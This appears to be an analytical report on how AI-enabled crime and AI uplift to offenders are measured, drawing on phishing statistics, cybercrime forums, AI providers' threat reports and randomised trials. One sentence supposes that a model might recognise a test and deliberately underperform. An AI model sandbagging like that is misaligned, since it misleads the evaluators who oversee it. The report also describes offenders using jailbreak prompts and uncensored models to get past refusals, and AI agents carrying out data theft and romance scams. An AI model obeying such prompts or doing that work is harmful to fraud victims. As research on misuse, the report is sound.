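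APWG (2026) counted 3.76 million phishing attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Columbia Engineering reported in 2025 that AI had written more than half of the spam in a study with the security company Barracuda. The study's lead author said that attackers were mainly using AI to correct typos and grammar, not to change their strategies. Spam is a broader category than phishing, but widespread AI use with almost no change in the number of attacks suggests that the supply of well-written emails was not the main limit on phishing.

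Reported phishing has risen in 2026. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts 1,069,681 attacks, 10.1% more than in the previous quarter, and June had the highest monthly total since April 2023. A separate count on the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* page shows reports rising 43% from February–April to May–July. However, APWG's second-quarter total was below the 1,130,393 it counted a year earlier (APWG, 2025). These figures cover what people report, and APWG notes that some email systems now block users from forwarding phishing messages to it.

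Losses have followed a different path, as the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows.

| Year | Phishing complaints | Phishing losses | Losses from all internet crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $20.9 billion |

The average loss per phishing complaint rose from about $63 to about $1,127, but this is weak evidence about AI. Although more persuasive messages could cause such a rise, which a count of websites would miss, the mix of complainants also changed. People aged 60 or over filed 2,856 phishing complaints in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025, while the total for all ages fell by a third. A shift that large probably reflects a change in who reports or how the FBI records complaints.

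The totals for all internet crime are no easier to interpret. Reported losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before criminals had ChatGPT, and by between 21% and 33% in each of the next three years. The largest dollar increases, however, came in 2024 and 2025. Complainants linked only $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI, but the FBI warns that many victims don't realise when a scammer has used AI.

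A single group can also shift these statistics. In the second quarter of 2026, the security company Fortra saw 88% more attempts to trick businesses into wiring money. It attributed much of the increase to one gang, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching and controls a large network of bank accounts to receive the money. A language model could write the invoices, but the gang would still need the accounts.

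How much defenders offset AI's help to offenders is also unclear. Columbia's lead author thought that cleaner text made spam harder to detect. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that his colleague Asaf Cidon was less concerned and thought AI-generated spam was nothing to worry about as long as it remained text. Even when an email fools both the filter and the customer, a bank can still stop the payment.

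### The case for acting on capability alone

Flat crime figures may only mean that criminals are slow to adopt new tools. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention gradual adoption as a rival explanation for the phishing data. It predicts a slow rise, whereas their bottleneck explanation predicts little change. The increase in 2026 fits gradual adoption somewhat better, but two quarters of growth to a level below that of mid-2025 aren't enough to decide between the two. Spammers adopted AI quickly, which is evidence against a long lag for simple uses. A lag of several years seems quite plausible for uses that require new skills or a new way of organising a crime.

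AI agents weaken the bottleneck argument more directly. If a model only writes emails, every other step can still limit the crime, but an agent that also finds the victims, answers their replies and sets up the website removes several limits at once. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study was reassuring in large part because a chatbot only answered questions, and agents have improved a great deal since. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do. An agent still has to get the money out, but a criminal who saves that much on other steps can afford to pay more for bank accounts.

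Tests can also understate what a determined user will get from a model, because a score can depend as much on the testers' method as on the model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and that testers can't look for a danger nobody has thought of.

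Waiting for evidence of harm makes sense only when society can survive the first cases. Phishing produces millions of incidents a year, so analysts can watch the trend and respond. An attack that could kill many people may be too rare to show a trend. Even after ten years without one, the yearly probability could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, assuming that the risk was constant and the years independent. Critics of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach can also argue that nobody reliably predicts which capabilities criminals will adopt, so developers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities.

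These objections justify precautions against severe harms before anyone has observed misuse, but they don't establish how often misuse will occur. A test result that justifies extra safeguards still can't show that the expected number of attacks has doubled.

### What a capability test establishes

A model that succeeds at a task can do at least that much in the test's conditions. A failure can set a maximum on the help that offenders would get, but only if the testers were better than the offenders at drawing out the capability. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can in principle do better than amateurs, especially if the testers can use a version without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task. But they doubt that current tests meet this standard, and they think testers may be unable to match a state's resources.

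Suppose thorough testers find that a model saves a scammer at most one hour per victim. Offenders no more skilled than the testers should save no more than that when using the same model for the same task. The increase in crime would then reach its maximum if every such offender used the model and spent every saved hour on more scams. The five assumptions determine how far below that maximum the real increase falls. The low scores in Mai and colleagues' fraud test don't establish such a maximum, because many of them may reflect refusals.

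The maximum no longer holds if offenders obtain better scaffolding, retrain the model, combine it with tools the testers lacked, or find a use that nobody tested. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can repeat the test and restrict access if the result changes. With an open-weight model, offenders have essentially the same means as the testers and unlimited time to improve on the testers' results, and the developer can't withdraw copies they already have.

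## What is known about actual criminal use of AI

Researchers learn how offenders have used AI from records kept for other reasons, such as forum posts, lists of banned accounts, victims' complaints and police files. Each covers only part of realised misuse, meaning harmful use of AI that has taken place rather than use that a test shows is possible. The records also conflict. Most members of cybercrime forums describe AI as a modest convenience, whereas AI companies describe lone operators running campaigns that used to take a team.

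### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crime that never enters official records. A fraud enters them only if the victim notices and reports it and an official logs it. A count of AI-enabled fraud misses even more cases, because someone also has to recognise that the offender used AI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that offenders commit 100,000 AI-assisted frauds in a year. If one victim in ten reports the fraud, and one in four of those recognises the AI, the official count is 2,500. If news stories about cloned voices then raise recognition to one in two, the count doubles to 5,000, even though the number of frauds has not changed. Some victims will also blame AI for a message that a person wrote, which inflates the count.

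The FBI's count has this problem. Complainants linked $893 million of their 2025 losses to AI, about 4% of all reported losses, but the true share could be much higher. Police statistics are usually even less informative, because police classify fraud by its legal type rather than by the software used.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Underground forums | What small-time offenders discuss, try and sell | Closed groups, states, and people who keep their successes quiet |
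| AI providers' threat reports | What offenders asked for and what the model answered | Undetected accounts, other companies' models, and most victims' losses |
| Victim complaints | Losses, and how the crime looked to the victim | Unreported crime, and AI that the victim didn't notice |
| Police statistics | Offences that police recorded | Unreported crime, and usually the tools the offender used |
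| Security companies' data | Attacks on their customers | Attacks on everyone else, and often whether a person or a model wrote the message |

Some of these sources also have a commercial interest in how misuse is reported. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn in their study of cybercrime forums, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend. AI providers have incentives both to publicise misuse and to play it down. A misuse report shows that the company monitors its models, and a frightening case also advertises how capable the model is, but too much misuse makes the company look bad. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its latest threat report in September 2026, according to the American broadcaster WDBO.

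MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI has said people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. This ratio alone is not reassuring, because a scammer may use one script on thousands of people, while checking a suspicious text message protects one person.

### What forum members do with AI

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write the code). They found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

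Hughes and colleagues drew 600 of the 3,203 threads at random, half of them spread across topics that a computer had identified. An AI model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. They found that the model's picks were misleading by themselves, because they consisted overwhelmingly of long discussions about coding, which were rare on the forums. That bias should have made successful AI coding look more common than it was, so it doesn't undermine their main finding that they saw very little successful AI coding in cybercrime.

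Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence on the forums to support the common worry that AI will let novices commit crimes that used to require skill. Novices could already get ready-made scripts, often for free, and these worked better for them than chatbot code, which they couldn't test or repair. Many also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and didn't want to learn from a machine.

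Members who could already program got more out of AI, which saved them time on ordinary tasks. They used it instead of searching the web for error messages and snippets of code to copy, although they had to check what it wrote. Many of the successes they reported came from day jobs and hobbies. When one member posted a method for disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that security analysts would be delighted if this was what they faced. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model.

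Technical skill was also less of an obstacle than outsiders often assume. Criminals had long been able to rent attack services or buy components, so the harder parts of the business were administration, finding customers and getting the money out. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of using AI agents for this work before 2026.

#### Criminal chatbots

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots without safeguards that were supposedly trained for crime. The best known is WormGPT. These chatbots got a lot of attention from the press and security companies. Most of the talk on the forums was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Users who tried the products often said they were not particularly useful. When the apparent developers of one such chatbot withdrew it, they admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight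 model.

Hughes and colleagues cite a study which found that 212 criminal AI services relied on only eight underlying systems, so counting the products on sale would greatly exaggerate the number of new tools. They also cite a study of 160 forum threads that found very little successful adoption of custom-made criminal chatbots.

#### Spam and romance fraud

AI made more difference to schemes that earned very little per attempt. Some forum members filled websites with articles to attract search traffic and earn advertising revenue. Their income was falling, partly because Google had begun to answer searches with AI summaries, and they responded by using AI to produce more articles. Others sold AI-written e-books. Such schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual editing.

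Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the methods working, which left people less to discuss. Discussion of criminal chatbots also declined, from early 2024, even though users had reported little success with them. The number of threads is therefore a poor measure of how many people use a tool.

Romance scammers, and people who sell sexual chat while posing as someone else, used AI in three main ways. Some used it to talk to more people at once, and others used generated pictures or a cloned voice to make fewer conversations more convincing. They also used it for supporting tasks, such as getting fake accounts past identity checks. Both trades had relied on ready-made photographs, videos and scripts for years. Sellers complained that customers had become suspicious of anything automated, and that some now preferred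 to talk to a companion they knew was an AI. A few sellers concluded that they could make more money by charging higher prices for genuine human attention.

These complaints suggest that AI can reduce the reward from a crime as well as the effort it takes. If every scammer sends ten times as many messages, the number of people willing to answer doesn't grow tenfold. Multiplying the new number of messages by today's success rate would therefore overestimate the number of successful scams.

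#### The reported effect of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues are generally critical of AI companies but report "compelling evidence" that safeguards add friction, meaning effort, cost, delay or risk that discourages a crime without making it impossible. From late 2024, forum members complained that prompts for getting round a model's refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to running open-weight models on their own computers, but these models were slower and less capable.

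The market for fake nude images of real people is a second piece of evidence. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for one image and $75 for 90. Few customers would have paid if they could easily have made the images themselves, as users of the chatbot Grok could in early 2026. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work. This seems a good idea, although a price of $1 also shows that buyers could get around the safeguards for very little money.

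This is weaker evidence that safeguards reduced crime than "compelling" implies. Complaints show that safeguards got in people's way, but not that anyone gave up a crime as a result, and members whose methods still worked had good reason to keep quiet about them. Much of the help that members valued was with ordinary programming and writing, which safeguards don't block.

The finding is also slightly at odds with the one about criminal chatbots. If novices gained almost nothing from chatbots that refused no requests, refusals can't be the main reason that novices gained so little from AI. Both findings could hold if the criminal chatbots ran on weak models and an unrestricted leading model would have helped novices more, but we can't test this with the forum data.

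#### The change after January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later read 575 threads from another sample, which ran to 10 July 2026. The main change was that large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They still used it overwhelmingly for the general programming that any business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and more people complained about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain.

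Wider use didn't clearly increase anyone's income. In a typical thread from this period, someone announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money. Members did use AI agents, mostly for tedious administrative work and for running automated social media accounts. Some members cheated others by selling fake access to Claude.

Many members also reported that freelance programming work was becoming scarce. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's main effect on cybercrime might be to put skilled developers out of work, some of whom would turn to fraud. This is speculation, but no capability test would detect such an effect, because it doesn't depend on whether a model can or will help with crime.

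#### What the forums leave out

Anyone can join most of these forums, so they provide little evidence about invitation-only groups, organised crime or states. Some offenders talk only in private, and some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in using deepfakes to defraud companies but little sign that forum members were doing it. They think more professional groups probably commit most of this fraud.

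They reply that a method that worked would spread, and that someone would soon be selling tools or tutorials for it on the forums. This is a good argument about novices, who depend on what others sell. It is much less convincing about a gang with its own programmers, which would gain nothing by sharing its methods.

### What AI providers find on their own systems

AI providers can see some misuse that doesn't show up on forums, because they have the users' conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Many involve espionage, surveillance or weapons, and only some are crimes for profit.

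One case was a studio in China that ran a network of more than 20 dating apps and promised that every profile was a real person. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, or an average of up to 94 per person. Users paid to keep chatting. This case shows how much a single organised group can differ from the AI romance schemes that forum members had described as small and rarely profitable.

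The studio still hired gig workers to make live video calls and follow customers on social media, which convinced users that the apps were genuine. It mixed these workers into the feed at a ratio of about one real person to three AI personas. AI had reduced the work of conversation, but it couldn't yet supply all the proof that someone was real. Anthropic could count the messages but gave no figure for how much money users lost, which a provider typically can't see.

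The report's cyber cases are harder to reconcile with the evidence from the forums. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them used AI agents to do nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 client organisations of a single software company. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

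These cases show that AI can carry out large parts of a serious attack, but not that novices can now do this, because the report has no count of the people who tried and failed, and several of its attackers were not novices. For example, a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose automated research produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to each attacker's speed, scale and depth, but it never observed the same people working without AI.

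Still, the cases limit how far anyone can generalise from the forums. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible sign of AI finding new vulnerabilities up to mid-2026, but at least one group was apparently using AI to find them routinely during the same months.

#### Counting banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a larger set of Anthropic's cases, 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. About 69% of the accounts had used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, a sign that an attack was already under way.

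They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things with less effort. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Selection bias is another problem, because they included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and investigators probably write more about the accounts that worry them. The scores also include potential harm, so a higher score doesn't mean more victims lost data. The report also says that the total number of offenders is growing, but this doesn't follow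 from a rising share of risky accounts among those banned.

The skill that Claude attributed to users correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. This need not contradict the forum finding that AI mainly helps people who are already skilled, because the score largely reflects what people attempted, whereas forum members were describing what worked for them. An unskilled user may ask for help with a dangerous attack and still fail to carry it out.

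#### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's reports put more emphasis on criminals using AI for old types of fraud. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), romance and investment scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less foreign. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (August 2026) covers an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance, investment and fake-police scams.

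OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a summary of the February report, reports that offenders typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different steps. When they do, each provider sees only part of the crime. Between February 2024, when it began publishing reports, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, including state-linked groups. That number depends on how hard the company looks and how it divides accounts into networks, so it can't be used as a crime rate.

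### Did abuse jump when ChatGPT appeared?

If AI increases crime, the increase might be visible in statistics that don't mention AI. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) used two public databases to look for such a change around 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses used in attacks or spam, and provided 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and provided 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023.

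They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and another after it:

weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after release + β₃ × time since release + error

Here β₂ is the sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend afterwards. The weekly number of abusive addresses jumped by 1.12 million (95% confidence interval 625,000 to 1.61 million), an increase of roughly a quarter over the 4.6 million or so that the earlier trend had reached. Weekly cryptocurrency scam reports jumped by 722, from about 950.

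The initial jump may not have lasted. After the release, the trend in abusive addresses fell by 16,670 a week, which Luu and Samuel call trivial compared with the jump of 1.12 million. But over the following 48 weeks, that reduction adds up to about 800,000, which would cancel about 70% of the jump. The change in trend isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, so the data are consistent with both a lasting increase and one that mostly disappeared within a year.

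For cryptocurrency scams, Luu and Samuel ran a second model that controlled for the price of Bitcoin and for the tendency of each week's count to resemble the previous week's. The estimated jump was still about 700 reports a week, but the confidence interval now ran from 58 to 1,342. The growth after the release was no longer statistically significant.

Even if the jump were certain, it wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused it, because the method can't separate the effect of the release from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before the release, and its collapse could easily have led to both new scams and more reports of old ones. The price of Bitcoin captures only part of the collapse's effect. Both databases also depend on who chooses to report, so a few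 large new contributors could raise the totals without any increase in abuse.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the immediate jump, because a great many offenders would have had to start using it within days. The forum threads from 2023 contain mostly excitement and early experiments, and counts of phishing websites fell that spring and then levelled off. Luu and Samuel advise caution in interpreting causality, but they also describe their results as evidence of AI's adverse effects on cybercrime.

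A comparison group would make the design much stronger. Researchers could compare scams that depend on persuasive writing with attacks that don't, such as automated password guessing, which software already did well before ChatGPT. If both rose equally in December 2022, ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with false release dates to see how often a jump appears without a release. The study shows that reports increased around the time of the release, but it gives little reason to attribute the increase to AI.

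### What "AI-enabled" means in each count

The sources disagree partly because they count different things. The FBI's $893 million covers losses that victims connected with AI. Guru and colleagues count accounts that used Claude for some step of an attack, whether or not the attack succeeded. The forum study counts discussions, many of which concern legal uses. Luu and Samuel do not measure AI use and instead treat the period after ChatGPT's release as the AI period.

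AI may also contribute little to an operation that uses it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a covert Russian influence campaign in Latin America. It rated the campaign Category 5, the highest rating it had yet given to an operation it disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. This was not a crime for profit, but a fraud gang could also use AI only for internal paperwork, such as staff rotas. The broadest definition of AI-enabled crime would still count all of that gang's victims.

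An estimate of misuse risk needs to count only the harm that would not have happened without AI. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write its messages and defrauds 120 people, when it would have defrauded 100 without it. All 120 frauds are AI-enabled, but AI added only 20. If the gang instead defrauds the same 100 people with half the staff, AI has raised its profits but added no victims.

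## How much AI helps an offender

The 20 extra victims of the gang that defrauded 120 people instead of 100 are the chatbot's uplift. More generally, uplift is how much better, faster or cheaper an offender does with an AI model than with the best alternative available without it:

uplift = result with the model − result with the best alternative

The result can be the number of victims, the chance that an attack succeeds, or the time or money each crime takes. A decrease in time or money is an improvement for the offender.

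*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, finds that leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. RAND has used the word for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, the AI Security Institute for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next. Comparing two versions of a model can't show whether a person using either one does better than a person with a search engine.

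### Gains that are easy to confuse

A model can be very good at a task and still provide no uplift, if the best alternative is just as good. For a newly released model, the alternatives include older models. A developer who measures only what its latest model adds may therefore find a small gain every time, even if AI as a whole adds a lot. For example, if each of ten successive releases lets a scammer defraud 10% more people than the release before, no single release looks alarming, but the scammer ends up with about 2.6 times as many victims.

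The gain per offender also differs from the gain in total crime. Suppose 1,000 scammers each defraud 10 people a year, and a new tool raises that to 12 for those who use it. This adds 2,000 victims a year if all of them adopt the tool, but only 100 if 50 do. If the tool also lets 500 newcomers defraud two people each, that adds another 1,000. An experiment can estimate the gain per user, but estimating the number of users and newcomers requires other evidence.

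Helping novices mainly increases the number of offenders, while helping experts makes existing offenders more productive. Most uplift experiments recruit novices, so they provide little evidence about experts. But on cybercrime forums, members who could already program got more out of AI than those who couldn't.

AI can improve each attempt or increase the number of attempts. A more persuasive message raises the share of targets who pay, and automated translation lets a scammer approach more people. Which of these helps more depends on the rest of the operation.

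### Crime scripts and bottlenecks

Cornish introduced crime scripts in 1994. He took the idea from cognitive psychology, in which a script is the routine a person follows in a familiar situation, such as eating at a restaurant. A crime script is the sequence of steps an offender must complete to commit a crime, from preparation to collecting the proceeds and avoiding detection. Writing out every step includes the dull ones that are easy to forget, such as a burglar finding a buyer for stolen jewellery.

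Gressel and colleagues put together something close to a script for romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with someone and then steer them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers. Low-level staff send mass messages, drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious, and spend weeks or months gaining the trust of the rest. Senior staff then take over to extract the money and launder it.

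In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on messaging and trust-building. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was used daily, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described a compound that had fully automated trust-building, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

The 87% is a guide to where AI could save labour, but not to how many more people would be defrauded. That depends on the bottleneck, the step that limits how much of the crime offenders can commit. The bottleneck may not be the step that employs the most people. A compound that can easily get more workers would save money by automating its chats, but might not defraud many more people. If police raids had made workers scarce, the same automation could let it defraud many more.

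In an invented example, a fraud crew gets 150 replies a day to its messages. It has enough staff to hold 40 conversations a day and enough bank accounts to launder 5 payments a day. One in 20 conversations ends in a payment, so the crew receives 2 payments a day, ignoring daily variation. The table shows what different kinds of help would be worth.

| Change | Replies | Conversations it can hold | Share that pay | Payments it can launder | Payments made |
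|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 40 | 1 in 20 | 5 | 2 |
| AI doubles the replies | 300 | 40 | 1 in 20 | 5 | 2 |
| AI doubles the share that pay | 150 | 40 | 1 in 10 | 5 | 4 |
| AI triples the conversations | 150 | 120 | 1 in 20 | 5 | 5 |
| AI triples the conversations and the crew doubles its laundering | 150 | 120 | 1 in 20 | 10 | 6 |

More replies wouldn't help the crew, because it already ignores 110 of them. Tripling the conversations would produce 6 payments a day, but the crew can launder only 5, so further improvements to the chatbot wouldn't help until the crew found more accounts to launder through. If a bank closed enough accounts that the crew could launder only 2 payments a day, even tripling the conversations would add nothing.

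How much an AI capability helps criminals depends on their bottleneck. The same chatbot can bring one crew three extra payments a day and bring none to a crew that is short of bank accounts. To estimate uplift, an analyst has to know the offender's bottleneck and check it again as the offender adapts.

### The AI Security Institute's fraud study

Mai and colleagues ran a fraud test at the AI Security Institute that divides each of three scams into six stages, much like a crime script. The test pairs each scam with three types of offender: a person with no technical skill, a person with some, and an organised group. Each pairing has a twelve-prompt sequence in a criminal and an innocent version, which makes 216 prompts in total.

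Mai and colleagues tested several of the fourteen models at more than one setting for how long the model reasons before answering. They also tried adding general instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards. They ran each of the 20,088 resulting combinations five times.

On the six-point scale for actionability, a 3 is a draft that needs work and a 5 is a tool that can carry out a task under human oversight. On the scale for information access, a 2 is what a basic web search would find, a 3 is information organised more efficiently than a person could by hand, and a 4 is detailed guidance that includes troubleshooting.

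Across all fourteen models, 5.6% of answers scored 4 or more on actionability, meaning ready to use or better. The rate for the two uncensored models was 22.5%. Judging by the number of settings tested, those two gave about one answer in fifteen, which would put the rate for the other twelve at roughly 4.4%. On these figures, the uncensored models account for only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers, so most came from models that still had at least some safeguards. In its summary, however, the AI Security Institute attributes the high-scoring answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards.

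Removing safeguards made much less difference to information access, where 10.7% of the uncensored models' answers scored 4 or more, compared with 7.5% overall. Mistral Medium, an unaltered model, had the highest predicted score for information when requests sounded innocent. This makes sense because training a small model not to refuse makes it more likely to comply but doesn't teach it anything about fraud.

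Giving an innocent pretext for the request raised the average score considerably, by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The type of offender had very little effect, and the added instructions had no detectable effect. The study can't show whether novices or organised groups would gain more, because the models gave all types of offender much the same answers and nobody tried to use them.

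#### The automated grader

Mai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for grading, choosing it over Claude Sonnet 3.7 after comparing both with human experts. On actionability, its agreement with the experts was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 between experts. On information access, it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.76).

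This is adequate for comparing models but less so for judging the rare high scores. If the grader wrongly gave a 4 to just 2 in 100 weaker answers, about a third of the 5.6% would be mistakes. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that some high scores may be errors.

#### Why fixed prompts may understate the help

Every model got the same twelve prompts regardless of its answers. This makes the comparison fair, but a real offender would adapt. After a refusal, they could rephrase the request, start a new chat or switch to another model. A reasoning model refused one request in one run because the earlier prompts had made the criminal purpose obvious, but answered the identical prompt with technical details in another run. An offender can keep trying and needs only one good answer. If every attempt had an independent 5.6% chance of producing something ready to use, ten attempts would have a 44%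 chance of producing at least one such answer. The attempts aren't independent, because some models refuse some requests every time, but the chance would still rise with repetition.

However, the prompts could overstate how much AI helps a novice, because police and policy experts had refined them and a beginner might not know what to ask at each stage. A high score also means only that the material looked usable to the grader, not that it would fool a victim or a bank.

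### Trials with human participants

Randomised trials measure uplift more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or with only the internet, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. The most detailed published results are in biology, because of concern that AI could help people make biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other group had internet access with AI tools blocked. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core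 tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With nine successes in total, this result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. These results make a very large gain unlikely, but a modest one is still quite plausible.

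Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer. They gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. The trial was only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

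The two trials used models of about the same age, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tasks. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, and both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In crime-script terms, AI helped with the step of finding answers, but other steps also held novices back.

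One of Zhang and colleagues' task sets also shows that uplift depends on what people can use without AI. Both groups received the main scientific paper they needed, and participants with AI did no better than those without it (scores of 0.53 and 0.58).

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested planning instead of laboratory work. In this Amazon-led study of an unreleased model, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

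Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did in a repeat test after Amazon added safeguards. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, so an evaluation of ability alone would have raised concern about all four types.

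#### Cybercrime and fraud

In 2024, before RAND's trial with lower-skilled attackers, Meta had 62 of its own volunteers attempt a hacking challenge with and without AI, and found no significant gain from AI. Models have since improved so much at hacking that this result is of little use. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent to attempt challenges from a national competition. A case study like this can show how a beginner works with an agent, but not how much better the beginner does than someone without one.

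For fraud, the closest evidence to a trial is Gressel and colleagues' week-long chat experiment, in which more people complied with the AI agent's request than with the human operators'. The participants were the targets, so the experiment measured how persuasive the agent was, not whether a scammer would make more money with AI. The requests also differed, with the humans recommending a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app. The human operators had only six hours of training and none of a professional scammer's experience, so they are a poor stand-in for the best alternative to AI. The agent's advantage over a practised scammer could be considerably smaller.

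#### Problems with the trials

Keeping AI out of the comparison group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Both would make uplift look smaller than it is. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that incentives can dramatically affect how well participants do.

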